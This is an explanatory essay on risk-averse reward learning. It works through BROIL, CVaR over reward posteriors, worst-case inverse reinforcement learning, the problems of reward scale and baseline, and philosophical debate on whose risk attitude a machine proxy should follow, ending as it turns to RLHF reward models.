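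*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses a set of possible reward weights instead of a posterior. The set contains all weights under which the expert's policy is within ε of optimal, and the learner maximises its worst return over that set. In one test, an expert moved through a 10×10 grid with four terrain types, and the learner then planned in a 50×50 grid that also had a fifth type. The learner avoided the fifth terrain completely and otherwise preferred the same terrain types as the expert.

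They also put two unfamiliar blocks on the track in CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to balance a pole. The learner had demonstrations from an expert who avoided the blue block but no information about the yellow one, so it avoided both. After it received demonstrations from a second expert who was willing to pass the yellow block, it used that side of the track too.

### Why worst-case policies can be too timid

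Huang and colleagues give an example with two routes. The expert takes the top route, which returns 100 under the reward function $R_1$ and 70 under $R_2$. The bottom route returns 90 under both. With ε = 25, both reward functions are consistent with the expert's choice, since she would lose only 20 by taking the top route under $R_2$. The worst-case learner therefore takes the bottom route.

That choice is sensible if $R_1$ and $R_2$ are about equally plausible. But the learner would make the same choice if $R_1$ had a probability of 99%, even though the top route would then return 99.7 on average. Huang and colleagues see an advantage in not assuming a distribution over rewards, but without one their learner can't give less weight to a far-fetched explanation.

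Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the worst case over a sample from the posterior, so it depends on the sample size. If a disastrous reward function has a probability of 0.1%, it has a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 100 and an 86% chance of appearing in a sample of 2,000. The robot may become more cautious just because someone gave it more computing time.

Worst-case planning also ignores how good the alternatives could be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and expect that the designer will need to answer follow-up questions. Brown and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

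### Why BROIL doesn't optimise value at risk

VaR is hard to optimise, though it seems like a natural compromise because it leaves out the most improbable reward functions and a learner can compute it for any given policy. Brown and colleagues cite a proof by Delage and Mannor (2010) that finding the policy with the best VaR under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and α = 0.95, the learner may ignore 100 of them, and there are about $10^{171}$ ways to choose which.

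VaR also gives counterintuitive results for hedges. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the driver objects to the left lane, a 4% chance that she objects to the right lane, and a 92% chance that she objects to neither. The return is −100 in a lane she objects to and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Returns over the posterior | VaR at α = 0.95 | CVaR at α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always left | −100 with probability 4% | 0 | −80 |
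| always right | −100 with probability 4% | 0 | −80 |
| choose at random | −50 with probability 8% | −50 | −50 |

Both lanes have a perfect VaR because a 4% chance of disaster is too small to affect it. The mixture has a worse VaR than either, so a search that improves a policy in small steps can get stuck at a local optimum even when a better policy exists. This can't happen with CVaR, because a mixture's CVaR is always at least as good as the corresponding average of the separate CVaRs. A policy that no small change can improve is therefore the best one overall.

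### From a policy to a linear program

The expected return of a policy isn't a linear function of its action probabilities, because probabilities at successive steps multiply. Brown and colleagues start from a classic reformulation that removes this problem. Instead of action probabilities, the learner chooses occupancies. The occupancy $u(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the car is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, with later visits discounted:

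$$u(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)\Big].$$

The expected return is then a weighted sum of the rewards:

$$\rho(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}u(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Not every list of non-negative numbers describes a possible policy. The car can only leave a state as often as it arrives there, so for every state $s'$,

$$\sum_a u(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,u(s,a),$$

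where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. These flow constraints are linear, and any non-negative $u$ that satisfies them corresponds to a policy.

Now suppose the learner has $N$ sampled reward functions $R_i$ with probabilities $p_i$, normally $1/N$ each. Write $\psi_i=\sum_{s,a}u(s,a)R_i(s,a)$ for the return under the $i$-th one. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_\sigma\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i\max(0,\sigma-\psi_i)\Big).$$

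Because the formula is itself a maximum over $\sigma$, the learner can search for the best $\sigma$ and the best occupancies at the same time. The only nonlinear part is $\max(0,\sigma-\psi_i)$, which the learner replaces with a new variable $z_i$ constrained to be at least 0 and at least $\sigma-\psi_i$. A larger $z_i$ lowers the score, so the solver sets each $z_i$ to the larger of these two bounds, which is the value it replaced.

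BROIL adds the mean with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The complete program is

$$\max_{u,\sigma,z}\;\;\lambda\sum_i p_i\psi_i+(1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)$$

subject to the flow constraints, $u\ge 0$, $z_i\ge 0$ and $z_i\ge\sigma-\psi_i$. (The standard-form version in the paper's appendix has a plus sign in front of the $z$ term. Anyone who copies it will get a program with no finite solution whenever λ is below 1.)

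BROIL optimises for the posterior mean reward when λ = 1 and for the CVaR alone when λ = 0. As α approaches 1, the CVaR becomes the policy's performance under the worst of the sampled reward functions. Both of the older approaches are therefore special cases of BROIL, at least if worst-case planning uses a posterior sample.

For a problem with 100 states, four actions and 2,000 sampled reward functions, the program has 2,401 variables. A solver can find the exact optimum in polynomial time. The last step is to turn the occupancies back into a policy:

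$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{u(s,a)}{\sum_{b}u(s,b)}.$$

If the car visits a state three times on average and turns left on two of those visits, it turns left there with probability 2/3. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but BROIL's optimal policy may have to randomise, as in the two-lane example.

### Checking the formula by hand

Suppose the learner has ten equally likely reward functions, and a gamble returns −1 under nine of them and −31 under the other. With α = 0.9, the CVaR should be the worst return, −31. If σ = −31, no return falls below σ, so the formula gives −31. If σ = −1, only the worst return falls below σ, by 30, so the formula gives −1 − 10 × 0.1 × 30 = −31. Any σ between these two values also gives −31, and any σ outside that range gives a lower result.

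The mean is −4, so BROIL's score for the gamble is

$$-4\lambda-31(1-\lambda)=27\lambda-31.$$

A sure −6 scores −6 at every λ. The gamble scores higher only if $27\lambda-31>-6$, that is, if $\lambda>25/27$, or about 0.93, so even a small weight on the CVaR is enough to reject it. Mixing the two options at random doesn't help, because the sure option is better under the one reward function that determines the CVaR. BROIL therefore switches abruptly from the sure option to the gamble as λ passes 25/27.

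Huang and colleagues' two routes show how BROIL differs from worst-case planning as evidence accumulates. The learner starts with equal probabilities for $R_1$ and $R_2$ and uses the Boltzmann model with $\beta$ = 0.1 for the expert.

| Times the expert takes the top route | Probability of $R_2$ | CVaR of the top route at α = 0.95 | BROIL's choice at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 70 | bottom (90) |
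| 2 | 2.6% | 84.5 | bottom (90) |
| 3 | 0.4% | 97.4 | top |

After three observations, BROIL takes the top route even with no weight on the mean. The worst-case learner keeps taking the bottom route no matter how often the expert takes the top one, because $R_2$ always stays in the set of consistent reward functions.

### Replacing machine parts

Brown and colleagues' first case study has a prior over reward functions but no demonstrator. A factory has many machines that age through four states, and in each state it can replace expensive parts or do nothing. The cost of replacement is normally distributed, while the cost of doing nothing has a gamma distribution with a low mean but a tail that gets longer as the machine ages.

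They sampled 2,000 reward functions and optimised with α = 0.99. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces anything, because doing nothing gives a higher average return. As λ falls, the policy starts to replace parts some of the time. With λ = 0, it replaces them with some probability in the second and third states and always in the fourth. The policies with λ below 1 had a slightly lower average return but a much better CVaR.

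Randomising makes sense here because a factory with many machines can replace parts in some and not in others. Its total cost is then close to the expected cost under whichever reward function is right.

The reported CVaR is likely to be somewhat optimistic, though. At α = 0.99, the worst 1% consists of only 20 of the 2,000 samples, and BROIL chooses the policy that does best on those particular samples. A designer could check for this by drawing new samples and recomputing the finished policy's CVaR on them.

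### One demonstration and some red cells

In the second case study, a small grid has red and white cells with unknown rewards and an exit in the bottom right corner. In the single demonstration, someone keeps to white cells on the way to the exit. This shows that red is worse than white but not by how much, and the demonstration doesn't cover the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior, with $\beta$ = 10, and set α = 0.95.

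With λ = 1, the policy takes the shortcut through the red cells. Surprisingly, the policy with λ = 0 also crosses a red cell. The posterior includes reward functions that make white cells nearly as bad as red ones, and under those a long detour is worse than a short crossing.

For example, suppose the shortcut crosses one red cell and one white cell, while the detour crosses five white cells. If the penalty is 0.7 for a white cell and 0.714 for a red one, the total is about 1.4 for the shortcut and 3.5 for the detour. If the penalties are 0.1 and 0.995, the totals are about 1.1 and 0.5. The shortcut therefore has the better worst case, 1.4 against 3.5. A second version of BROIL, which measures each return relative to the demonstrator's return under the same reward function, avoids red completely at λ = 0 and takes more shortcuts as λ rises.

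Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and with Syed and colleagues' linear program. The maximum-entropy method fits one reward function and chooses the most random policy that matches the demonstrator's average feature totals. Its policy sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. The linear program's policy avoided red cells but often wandered before leaving the grid. BROIL had a higher mean and a higher CVaR than either method.

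Brown and colleagues evaluated all the policies on the posterior that BROIL had optimised for. Because BROIL finds the exact optimum, no other policy could have scored higher on its objective. The experiment shows how far the other policies fell short of BROIL on this grid, but not that BROIL would do better under a particular person's true reward function.

The comparison with Syed and colleagues also used a modified version of their method. The original requires the designer to say which features are good, but Brown and colleagues dropped that requirement to give both methods the same information. Without the requirement, the worst-case margin over the demonstrator cannot be positive, because the adversary can turn any difference in feature totals into a loss. The learner does best by copying the demonstrator's totals exactly, which probably explains the wandering. The original method can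 score above zero by improving on the demonstrator in every feature.

### Following a gradient instead

BROIL's linear program needs a list of all the states and the exact transition probabilities. A robot arm with continuous joint angles has neither. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, keep BROIL's objective but improve a policy gradually by trial and error. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and each round works as follows:

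1. Run the current policy several times and record the runs.
2. Compute the average return $v_i$ of those runs under each sampled reward function $R_i$.
3. Set $\sigma^*$ to whichever $v_i$ maximises the CVaR formula.
4. Give each reward function the weight
$$\omega_i=p_i\Big(\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i\le\sigma^*]\Big).$$
5. Change θ a little in the direction $\sum_i\omega_i\nabla_\theta v_i$, which raises the weighted returns.

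In the example with ten reward functions, take λ = 0.5 and α = 0.9. The reward function that gives −31 gets a weight of 0.1 × (0.5 + 5) = 0.55, and the other nine get 0.05 each. So the next change to the policy depends mostly on the reward function under which it currently does worst. (Here σ = −1 and σ = −31 both maximise the formula. A programmer should choose −31, because with −1 the rule would treat all ten reward functions as part of the tail.)

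The learner needs only modestly more computation than an ordinary policy-gradient method. It has to score every run under all $N$ reward functions, but it doesn't need more runs. By contrast, Javed and colleagues say that Huang and colleagues' approach requires solving a complete planning problem hundreds of times.

They first tested the method with a known prior. In one task, a simulated robot could take a short route to its goal through a grey area. The effect of entering the grey area was +50 with probability 40%, +40 with probability 30%, 0 with probability 20%, and −40 or −500 with probability 5% each. The mean is +5, so a risk-neutral robot should go through. (The paper's printed formula reverses the sign, but −500 is the bad case in its text.) With a high λ, the robot went straight through. With λ = 0.45, it partly avoided the area, and with a low λ, it took a longer path almost entirely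 outside.

The results were similar in two other tasks. In CartPole, the reward was the cart's position multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 0.2, so the left side was better on average and the centre was safest. In the other task, a two-jointed arm had an 80% chance of a bonus for entering a red area and a 10% chance of a penalty. The arm entered the area less often as λ fell.

### Learning from a few comparisons

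In the more interesting tests, Javed and colleagues started from human feedback, using B-REX to compute a reward posterior from three to five comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot should pick up rubbish in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. In Reacher, an arm should touch a target, but none of the demonstrations show whether it may pass through an uncertain region that is sometimes in the way.

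| Method | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey area | Reacher: steps in uncertain region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copying the demonstrator's actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| most likely reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| mean of the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| policy-gradient BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The fairest comparison is with optimising for the mean reward, because that method used the same kind of posterior. In TrashBot, the mean reward function rewarded being in the white area about as much as picking up rubbish, so the robot had little reason to pick any up. Many reward functions in the posterior penalised being in the white area. A policy that also had to do well under those functions couldn't rely on staying there, and the surest way to earn reward was to pick up rubbish.

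Caution therefore improved performance on the task itself. That can happen when the mean reward function is a poor guide to the true one. In Reacher, the weight on the uncertain region ranged from −1 to +1, and its mean happened to be positive, so planning for the mean sent the arm through that region. The average step counts at the target are too close to distinguish the two methods, given standard deviations of 60 to 70 steps.

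In the Atari game Boxing, policy-gradient BROIL scored 23.9 on average, and the five other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. The reward functions used only three features: hitting the opponent, getting hit and staying away. Javed and colleagues leave learning from raw images for future work.

The choice of λ weakens these results. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the best λ they tried (0.8 and 0.3, respectively). For Reacher they used 0.15. Someone who deploys a robot doesn't know the true reward function, so they can't try several values and keep the one that scores best under it. The results show that a good λ existed in each task, but a designer who had to choose in advance might have done worse.

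### What is lost without the linear program

The linear program finds the best policy for the given samples. The gradient method can stop at a local optimum, and it works with noisy estimates of the returns.

In the task with the grey area, the policy trained with λ = 0 had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the policy trained with λ = 0.2. An exact method couldn't produce this result, because at λ = 0 it would find the policy with the highest possible CVaR. Javed and colleagues attribute the instability to the sharp cut-off in step 4. A small change to the policy can move a reward function into or out of the tail, which makes that function's weight jump. With λ = 0, reward functions outside the tail have no influence.

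The entropic risk measure, which changes smoothly instead of cutting off the tail, gave similar results. A designer who wants a very cautious policy in a continuous environment should therefore train with several values of λ and check the CVaR of each policy, instead of assuming that the lowest λ gave the safest one.

### The reviewers' objections

The NeurIPS reviewers all agreed that the conference should accept the paper by Brown and colleagues, but one described the experiments as "a bit toy and small-scale", and others also asked for larger problems. The published paper partly addresses this by reporting runtimes. On a laptop, BROIL took about two minutes to solve a grid with 3,600 states once it had the reward functions. This shows that the program itself scales well, but not that the resulting behaviour is good in realistic tasks. Another request was for a version that doesn't need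 a separate variable for every state and action, which the gradient method provides.

A reviewer noticed that the λ = 0 policy in the red-cell grid differed from the demonstration in one state. The published explanation is that $\beta$ = 10 allows for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. With a much larger $\beta$, the policy matched every demonstrated action.

Another concern was the assumption that rewards are a linear combination of features. Brown and colleagues reply in the paper that the features can be complicated nonlinear functions of the state, which a neural network could learn. But the method then depends on the learned features, and the Breakout results with B-REX showed that different ways of training the network can lead to very different tails.

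The reviewers' most serious objection was that BROIL relies on a correct posterior. One called misspecification of the prior "the key issue", and another asked for theory or experiments on how BROIL performs when the distribution is wrong. The paper suggests combining BROIL with methods that tolerate bad demonstrations or poor priors, but doesn't test BROIL with a wrong posterior.

In the example with ten reward functions, a mistaken model of the demonstrator could rule out the one under which the gamble returns −31. Every remaining return from the gamble would then be −1, so it would beat the sure −6 at every λ and every α. The gridworld tests in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed that even ordinary approximation error matters.

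Alongside their warning that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety, Brown and colleagues point out that financial systems still crash despite using risk-sensitive measures.

### No caution about chance

BROIL's standard objective is also risk-neutral about chance outcomes, because each $\psi_i$ is an expected return. Among the three routes, the ice scores higher than the detour even at BROIL's most cautious setting.

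The TrashBot experiment also included risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), which is cautious about chance outcomes rather than about the reward function. It applies a CVaR to the outcomes of runs under a single learned reward function. RAIL collected 1.1 pieces of rubbish and spent 2.2 steps in the grey area, while policy-gradient BROIL collected 8.4 pieces and spent 0.1 steps there. Javed and colleagues attribute RAIL's result to its lack of caution about the reward function. However, RAIL also learned only from the better demonstration in each pair and didn't use the B-REX posterior, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution. The result is still consistent with the idea that caution about chance outcomes can't replace caution about the reward.

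A designer who wants both can't replace $\psi_i$ with a CVaR over outcomes and run the same program, because the program relies on expected return being linear in the occupancies, and a CVaR over outcomes isn't. The computation also gets harder. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier method that optimises CVaR over outcomes for a single known reward function, which took two hours on a grid about the size of one that BROIL solved in two minutes.

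## Setting the scale, the baseline and the degree of caution

BROIL averages the returns in the worst part of the reward posterior, so its choice depends on whether a return of −10 under one reward function is worse than a return of −8 under another. We can't learn this from the driver's behaviour, which shows only how she ranks her options under the one reward function she has.

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step of an endless run raises every policy's return by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same and the constant cancels out of the Boltzmann formula. (If a policy can end the run early, the constant does matter, because it favours longer or shorter runs.) The learner therefore can't tell from demonstrations whether a constant was added, and any such constants in a posterior come from the prior. Demonstrations don't determine the scale of the rewards either,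 since the learner can't separate it from β.

### Two policies and two reward functions

In this constructed example, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equally likely, and the learner compares policies by the CVaR over the worse half of the posterior (α = 0.5), which here is the lower of a policy's two returns. The last column applies the same measure to regret, which is a policy's shortfall from the better of the two policies under each reward function, and so gives the larger of its two regrets.

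| Version | Returns of P under $R_1$, $R_2$ | Returns of Q under $R_1$, $R_2$ | Better mean | Better CVaR | Smaller worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0, −10 | −8, −1 | Q (−4.5 against −5) | Q (−8 against −10) | Q (8 against 9) |
| 5 added under $R_2$ | 0, −5 | −8, 4 | Q (−2 against −2.5) | P (−5 against −8) | Q (8 against 9) |
| doubled under $R_1$ | 0, −10 | −16, −1 | P (−5 against −8.5) | P (−10 against −16) | P (9 against 16) |

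Adding 5 to every return under $R_2$ changes nobody's preferences. Someone with reward function $R_2$ still prefers Q by 9, and Q's mean return is still higher by 0.5, but P now has the better CVaR. The constant doesn't affect regret, because the best return also rises by 5.

Doubling the scale of $R_1$ flips the choice by regret and the choice by the mean. The scale is therefore a problem for every method that combines several reward functions, including planning for the posterior mean, whereas the constant is a problem only for tail measures. Economists face the same difficulty when they compare people's utilities. Adding utilities requires a common unit, and giving priority to the worst-off person also requires a common zero.

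Randomising makes the change gradual but doesn't remove the problem. A BROIL learner with λ = 0 would mix the two policies, choosing P 41% of the time in the original version and 71% of the time after 5 is added.

### What each remedy assumes

Researchers usually set the scale by fixing the size of the reward weights. Brown and Niekum make the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, while Brown and colleagues make the squares add up to 1 in their BROIL experiments. Both rules assume that the driver's preferences are equally strong overall, whichever reward function she has.

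The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose only one feature matters under $R_1$, while two features matter equally under $R_2$. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, the weights have sizes 1 and 0 under $R_1$ and 0.71 each under $R_2$. If the absolute values add up to 1, the weights under $R_2$ shrink to 0.5 each, which reduces every return under $R_2$ by 29%. P's worst regret would fall from 9 to 6.4, and P would beat Q. Measuring a delay in seconds instead of minutes can have a similar effect.

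Assuming a value for β also sets a scale, because it lets the learner infer how much the driver cares about something from how often she makes mistakes. But people also make mistakes for other reasons, such as forgetting. A driver who sometimes forgets to check her mirror but never misses the turn to her favourite bakery would seem to care more about the bakery than about checking her mirror.

Whether to use absolute return or regret is a separate choice. Absolute return makes sense if some outcome has the same value under every reward function. In the paving example, going round scores 4 under both "keep off" and "road", so the two reward functions share a reference point.

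Regret against the best policy needs no such reference point, but it depends on which other policies are available. Suppose we add a third policy, T, that returns 3 under $R_1$ and −30 under $R_2$. T raises the best return under $R_1$ from 0 to 3, so the worst regrets become 9 for P, 11 for Q and 29 for T. Adding T therefore makes the learner switch from Q to P, although the learner would never choose T.

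BROIL's baseline regret compares the policy with the demonstrator instead:

$$\psi(\pi,R)=\rho(\pi,R)-\rho(\pi_E,R).$$

This also cancels the constant if both returns contain it equally, and the learner doesn't have to find the best policy for each reward function. The baseline lowers every policy's mean by the same amount, so it affects the choice only through the CVaR and makes no difference at λ = 1.

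The choice now depends on how well the demonstrator did. If her policy returned −2 under $R_1$ and −9 under $R_2$, P's margins over her would be 2 and −1, and Q's would be −6 and 8, so the learner would choose P. If her policy returned −7 and −2 instead, P's margins would be 7 and −8, and Q's would be −1 and 1, so the learner would choose Q.

A ratio can remove both the constant and the scale. The stopping rule of Trinh and colleagues divides a policy's loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random. If "at random" means choosing P or Q with equal probability, P and Q both have a worst ratio of 2, so they tie. Doubling $R_1$ wouldn't change that. However, this ratio treats the stakes as equal under every reward function, so a slight preference for one lane would count as much as a strong objection to running people over.

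| Measure | Affected by a constant | Affected by the scale | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute return | yes | yes | zero means the same under every reward function |
| regret against the best policy | no | yes | the list of available policies is the relevant one |
| baseline regret | no | yes | the demonstrator's performance is an acceptable standard |
| loss divided by a random policy's loss | no | no | every reward function has equal stakes |

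### How the baseline changed the route

The choice of measure explains why, in the red-cell grid at λ = 0, BROIL crossed a red cell when it used absolute returns but avoided red cells when it used baseline regret.

In the earlier illustration, the shortcut crosses one red cell and one white cell, and the detour crosses five white cells. The penalties are either 0.7 for white and 0.714 for red, or 0.1 for white and 0.995 for red. Suppose the demonstrator crossed five white cells on her own run.

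| Measure | Shortcut, worst case | Detour, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute return | −1.4 | −3.5 | shortcut |
| regret against the best policy | 0.6 | 2.1 | shortcut |
| margin over the demonstrator | −0.6 | 0 | detour |

If white cells carry a large penalty, the detour incurs a penalty of 3.5, but the demonstrator incurred the same penalty. The detour is therefore not a failure under baseline regret, and the remaining danger is that red cells are much worse than white ones.

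Brown and colleagues found the same pattern across their posterior. The baseline-regret policy's returns followed the demonstrator's more closely, while the absolute-return policy's returns were more even. They note that in reinforcement learning, regret is the more appropriate measure if a good baseline policy is available. That seems reasonable for a car that replaces a competent driver. With a poor demonstrator it could be dangerous, because a policy that loses 45 looks acceptable under a reward function where the demonstrator loses 50.

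A designer can avoid some of these assumptions by measuring every reward function in a common unit, such as the toll that the driver would pay to avoid each outcome. This works if the uncertainty is about how she values paving, not how she values money. The designer can also easily test how much the scale matters. In the original version of the example, Q has the smaller worst regret only until the scale of $R_1$ rises by 12.5%, so that result is too sensitive to scale to be reliable. On the red paving, crossing loses 94 if the driver objects, and going round loses 6 if she doesn't. At α = 0.95, going round remains the better choice by regret unless the scale of "keep off" falls to about a sixteenth of its original value.

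### The worst case without probabilities

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) represent uncertainty about the reward with a set of reward functions instead of a posterior. Each piece of feedback, such as an optimal demonstration or a comparison of two trajectories, rules out some reward functions, and those that remain form the feasible set. They argue that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward function. They propose choosing the policy whose largest loss over the set is smallest.

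The definition of loss depends on what the learner will do with the reward function. For planning, Lazzati and Metelli use regret against the best policy. For imitation, they use the absolute difference between the learner's return and the demonstrator's, so doing better than her also counts as an error. In the red-cell illustration, when the shortcut beats her return by 2.1, its imitation error would be 2.1.

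They call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task. For planning with the original P and Q, this would be 8 if the learner had to choose one of them and about 4.2 if it could mix them. When the figure is too high, they recommend collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee. It is useful that the measure is specific to a task, because the driver's recorded trips may be uninformative about a town with red paving but adequate for a motorway.

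The problem of scale remains even without probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli restrict rewards to the range from 0 to 1 at each step. If a demonstration shows only that a policy is optimal, then for any reward function in the feasible set, every stretched copy that fits this range is also in the set. Stretching increases the regret, so the worst case always uses the full range, even if the driver barely cares about the difference. Feedback on how often a person prefers one trajectory to another limits the stretching, but only if we assume a known link between choice frequencies and strength of preference.

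### Whose attitude should set α and λ

After fixing the scale and the baseline, someone still has to decide how cautious the learner should be. Under BROIL's objective, a point of return in the tail counts

$$\frac{\lambda+(1-\lambda)/(1-\alpha)}{\lambda}$$

times as much as an equally probable point elsewhere. With α = 0.95, the factor is 21 for λ = 0.5 and about 3.2 for λ = 0.9. This is probably an easier way to discuss the setting with a user than asking for a value of λ.

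Brown and colleagues would base the degree of caution on the stakes of the application, with more caution for a car than for a vacuuming robot. Brown and Niekum would also consider the user's risk aversion, but they don't say which should take priority if the two conflict.

However, high stakes alone don't justify a higher α. Multiplying every return under every reward function by 100 also multiplies the mean and the CVaR by 100, so BROIL selects the same policy. A car needs a more cautious setting than a vacuum cleaner only if its rewards leave something out. They may understate how much worse a crash is than a delay, which is quite likely with a uniform prior over weights of fixed size, or they may omit the interests of pedestrians, who never agreed to the risk.

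### One driver or a whole fleet

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks on whose behalf a machine decides, which she calls the moral proxy problem. The machine could act for the individual user, or for a designer or regulator who controls many machines at once. She argues that the answer determines how the machine should treat risk.

In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But the same caution looks unreasonable in a designer who has to set the rule for 100 independent cases. The cautious rule saves 100 people for certain, while the risky rule saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

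In another case, a self-driving car approaches a stumbling pedestrian. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing one person, while changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such situations, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200. There is only about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250.

Thoma concludes that a proxy for an individual should be able to share that individual's aversion to risk, perhaps through an adjustable setting, while a proxy for a designer or regulator should be risk-neutral. Cautious individual settings almost certainly lead to more deaths overall, but a risk-neutral rule imposes choices that many users would reject. She doesn't think a machine can be a proxy for both, because the two points of view require different decisions.

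Her argument for neutrality relies on independent cases with known probabilities. It does not justify a fleet designer being neutral about a single learned reward function, because an error in that function affects every trip in the same way.

If each car learned its own driver's preferences, some errors would average out. On route C, crossing red ground returns −1 with probability 0.9 and −31 with probability 0.1, so the average over 1,000 independent drivers would have a standard deviation of only about 0.28. But about 100 of those drivers would get −31 on every trip. A false assumption in the model used for all the drivers would also make the cars' errors correlated again.

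### The represented person's attitude

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another (2022)* surveys what philosophers say about choosing for a single person. In one example, a patient can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. The average loss from the gamble is only 1.8 years, but many people would reasonably decline it. Someone choosing for the patient might be free to apply any reasonable attitude to risk, might have to apply a particular one, or might have to follow the patient's own.

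The philosopher Lara Buchak combines the last two options. She would follow the person's own attitude if it is known, and otherwise use the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. She argues that someone could reasonably complain about a bigger risk, but not about caution within those limits. For the icy short cut, this default ignores how common each attitude is among drivers, whereas a joint posterior over rewards and attitudes would average over the attitudes.

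Buchak has also defended the default as fair to the person's possible future selves, because it gives priority to the worst-off of them. The survey objects that this would seem to justify caution even when the person is known to be more willing to take risks. In the abstract of a July talk, Buchak (2026) still closely links risky choices for another person to the distribution of benefits and burdens across people, and proposes a principle that covers both known and unknown attitudes to risk.

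Other philosophers disagree about both parts of the principle. According to the survey, Bovens thinks a decision-maker may be more cautious than the person would be, because the decision-maker is responsible if things go badly. Hecht defends gambling on behalf of someone whose attitude to risk is unknown if the gamble gives them a chance to reach a minimally decent life.

Some philosophers also object to extending the principle from one person to society. Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that Buchak's approach can recommend choices that violate everyone's preferences, or that guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, calls two of its premises untenable, and Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, disputes that it requires caution on behalf of future generations.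 These objections count against applying the principle mechanically to a fleet, but they don't refute it for one driver and one car.

Following the person's own attitude also requires measuring it. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, treat the risk attitudes of AI agents as part of aligning them with users, developers and society. They consider people's track records and descriptions of their general attitude more reliable than their choices among lotteries. They therefore suggest that assigning users to a few preset risk classes may work better than learning each user's attitude. Their doubt about lottery choices is a reason to be wary of an attitude inferred from a few hypothetical gambles, though observed toll payments are closer to a track record.

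### Why her attitude to gambles doesn't settle the matter

Even a perfect measurement of the driver's risk attitude would not determine α and λ. She knows whether she objects to crossing the red paving, so crossing it isn't a gamble for her. Her attitude to ice therefore doesn't show how the car should act on its own uncertainty about whether she objects.

No amount of further evidence about the demonstrator's gambles would help, as P and Q show. If she evaluates gambles by CVaR, adding a constant to all her returns does not change any of her choices, including the risky ones. But adding 5 to every return under $R_2$ reverses the learner's choice between P and Q. Two learners could therefore agree completely about how she would behave under $R_1$ and under $R_2$ and still disagree about which policy is the cautious one.

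For the same reason, Buchak's default for unknown attitudes doesn't apply to unknown values. With known gambles, a sure outcome is usually available as the cautious choice. But if the car has no information about which of two lanes the driver objects to, neither lane is more cautious than the other.

The driver may have a view about how the car should act when it is unsure what she wants, but the designer has to ask about this separately from her attitude to risk on the road. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* points out that a cautious person might want, or at least tolerate, a more daring proxy. Conversely, someone who happily takes risks on ice may resent a car that guesses what she wants when it could have asked. Her view would probably depend on whether she can correct the car afterwards, which has no bearing on the danger of a skid.

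Her answer is a good basis for α and λ when she is the only person affected. When a mistake would harm pedestrians, or when thousands of cars share one learned reward function, the operator has to set a minimum level of caution and take responsibility for it.

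## Caution about reward models in language-model training

A company that trains a chatbot is in much the same position as the operator of a fleet of cars, because one learned reward function shapes every conversation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters take the demonstrator's place. They compare two answers to the same prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict their choices. The usual formula for a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ is the Bradley–Terry model:

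$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

The company then trains the language model, which is the policy $\pi$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. Here β is the weight of that penalty, not a person's reliability. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so the scores change the model more when β is smaller.

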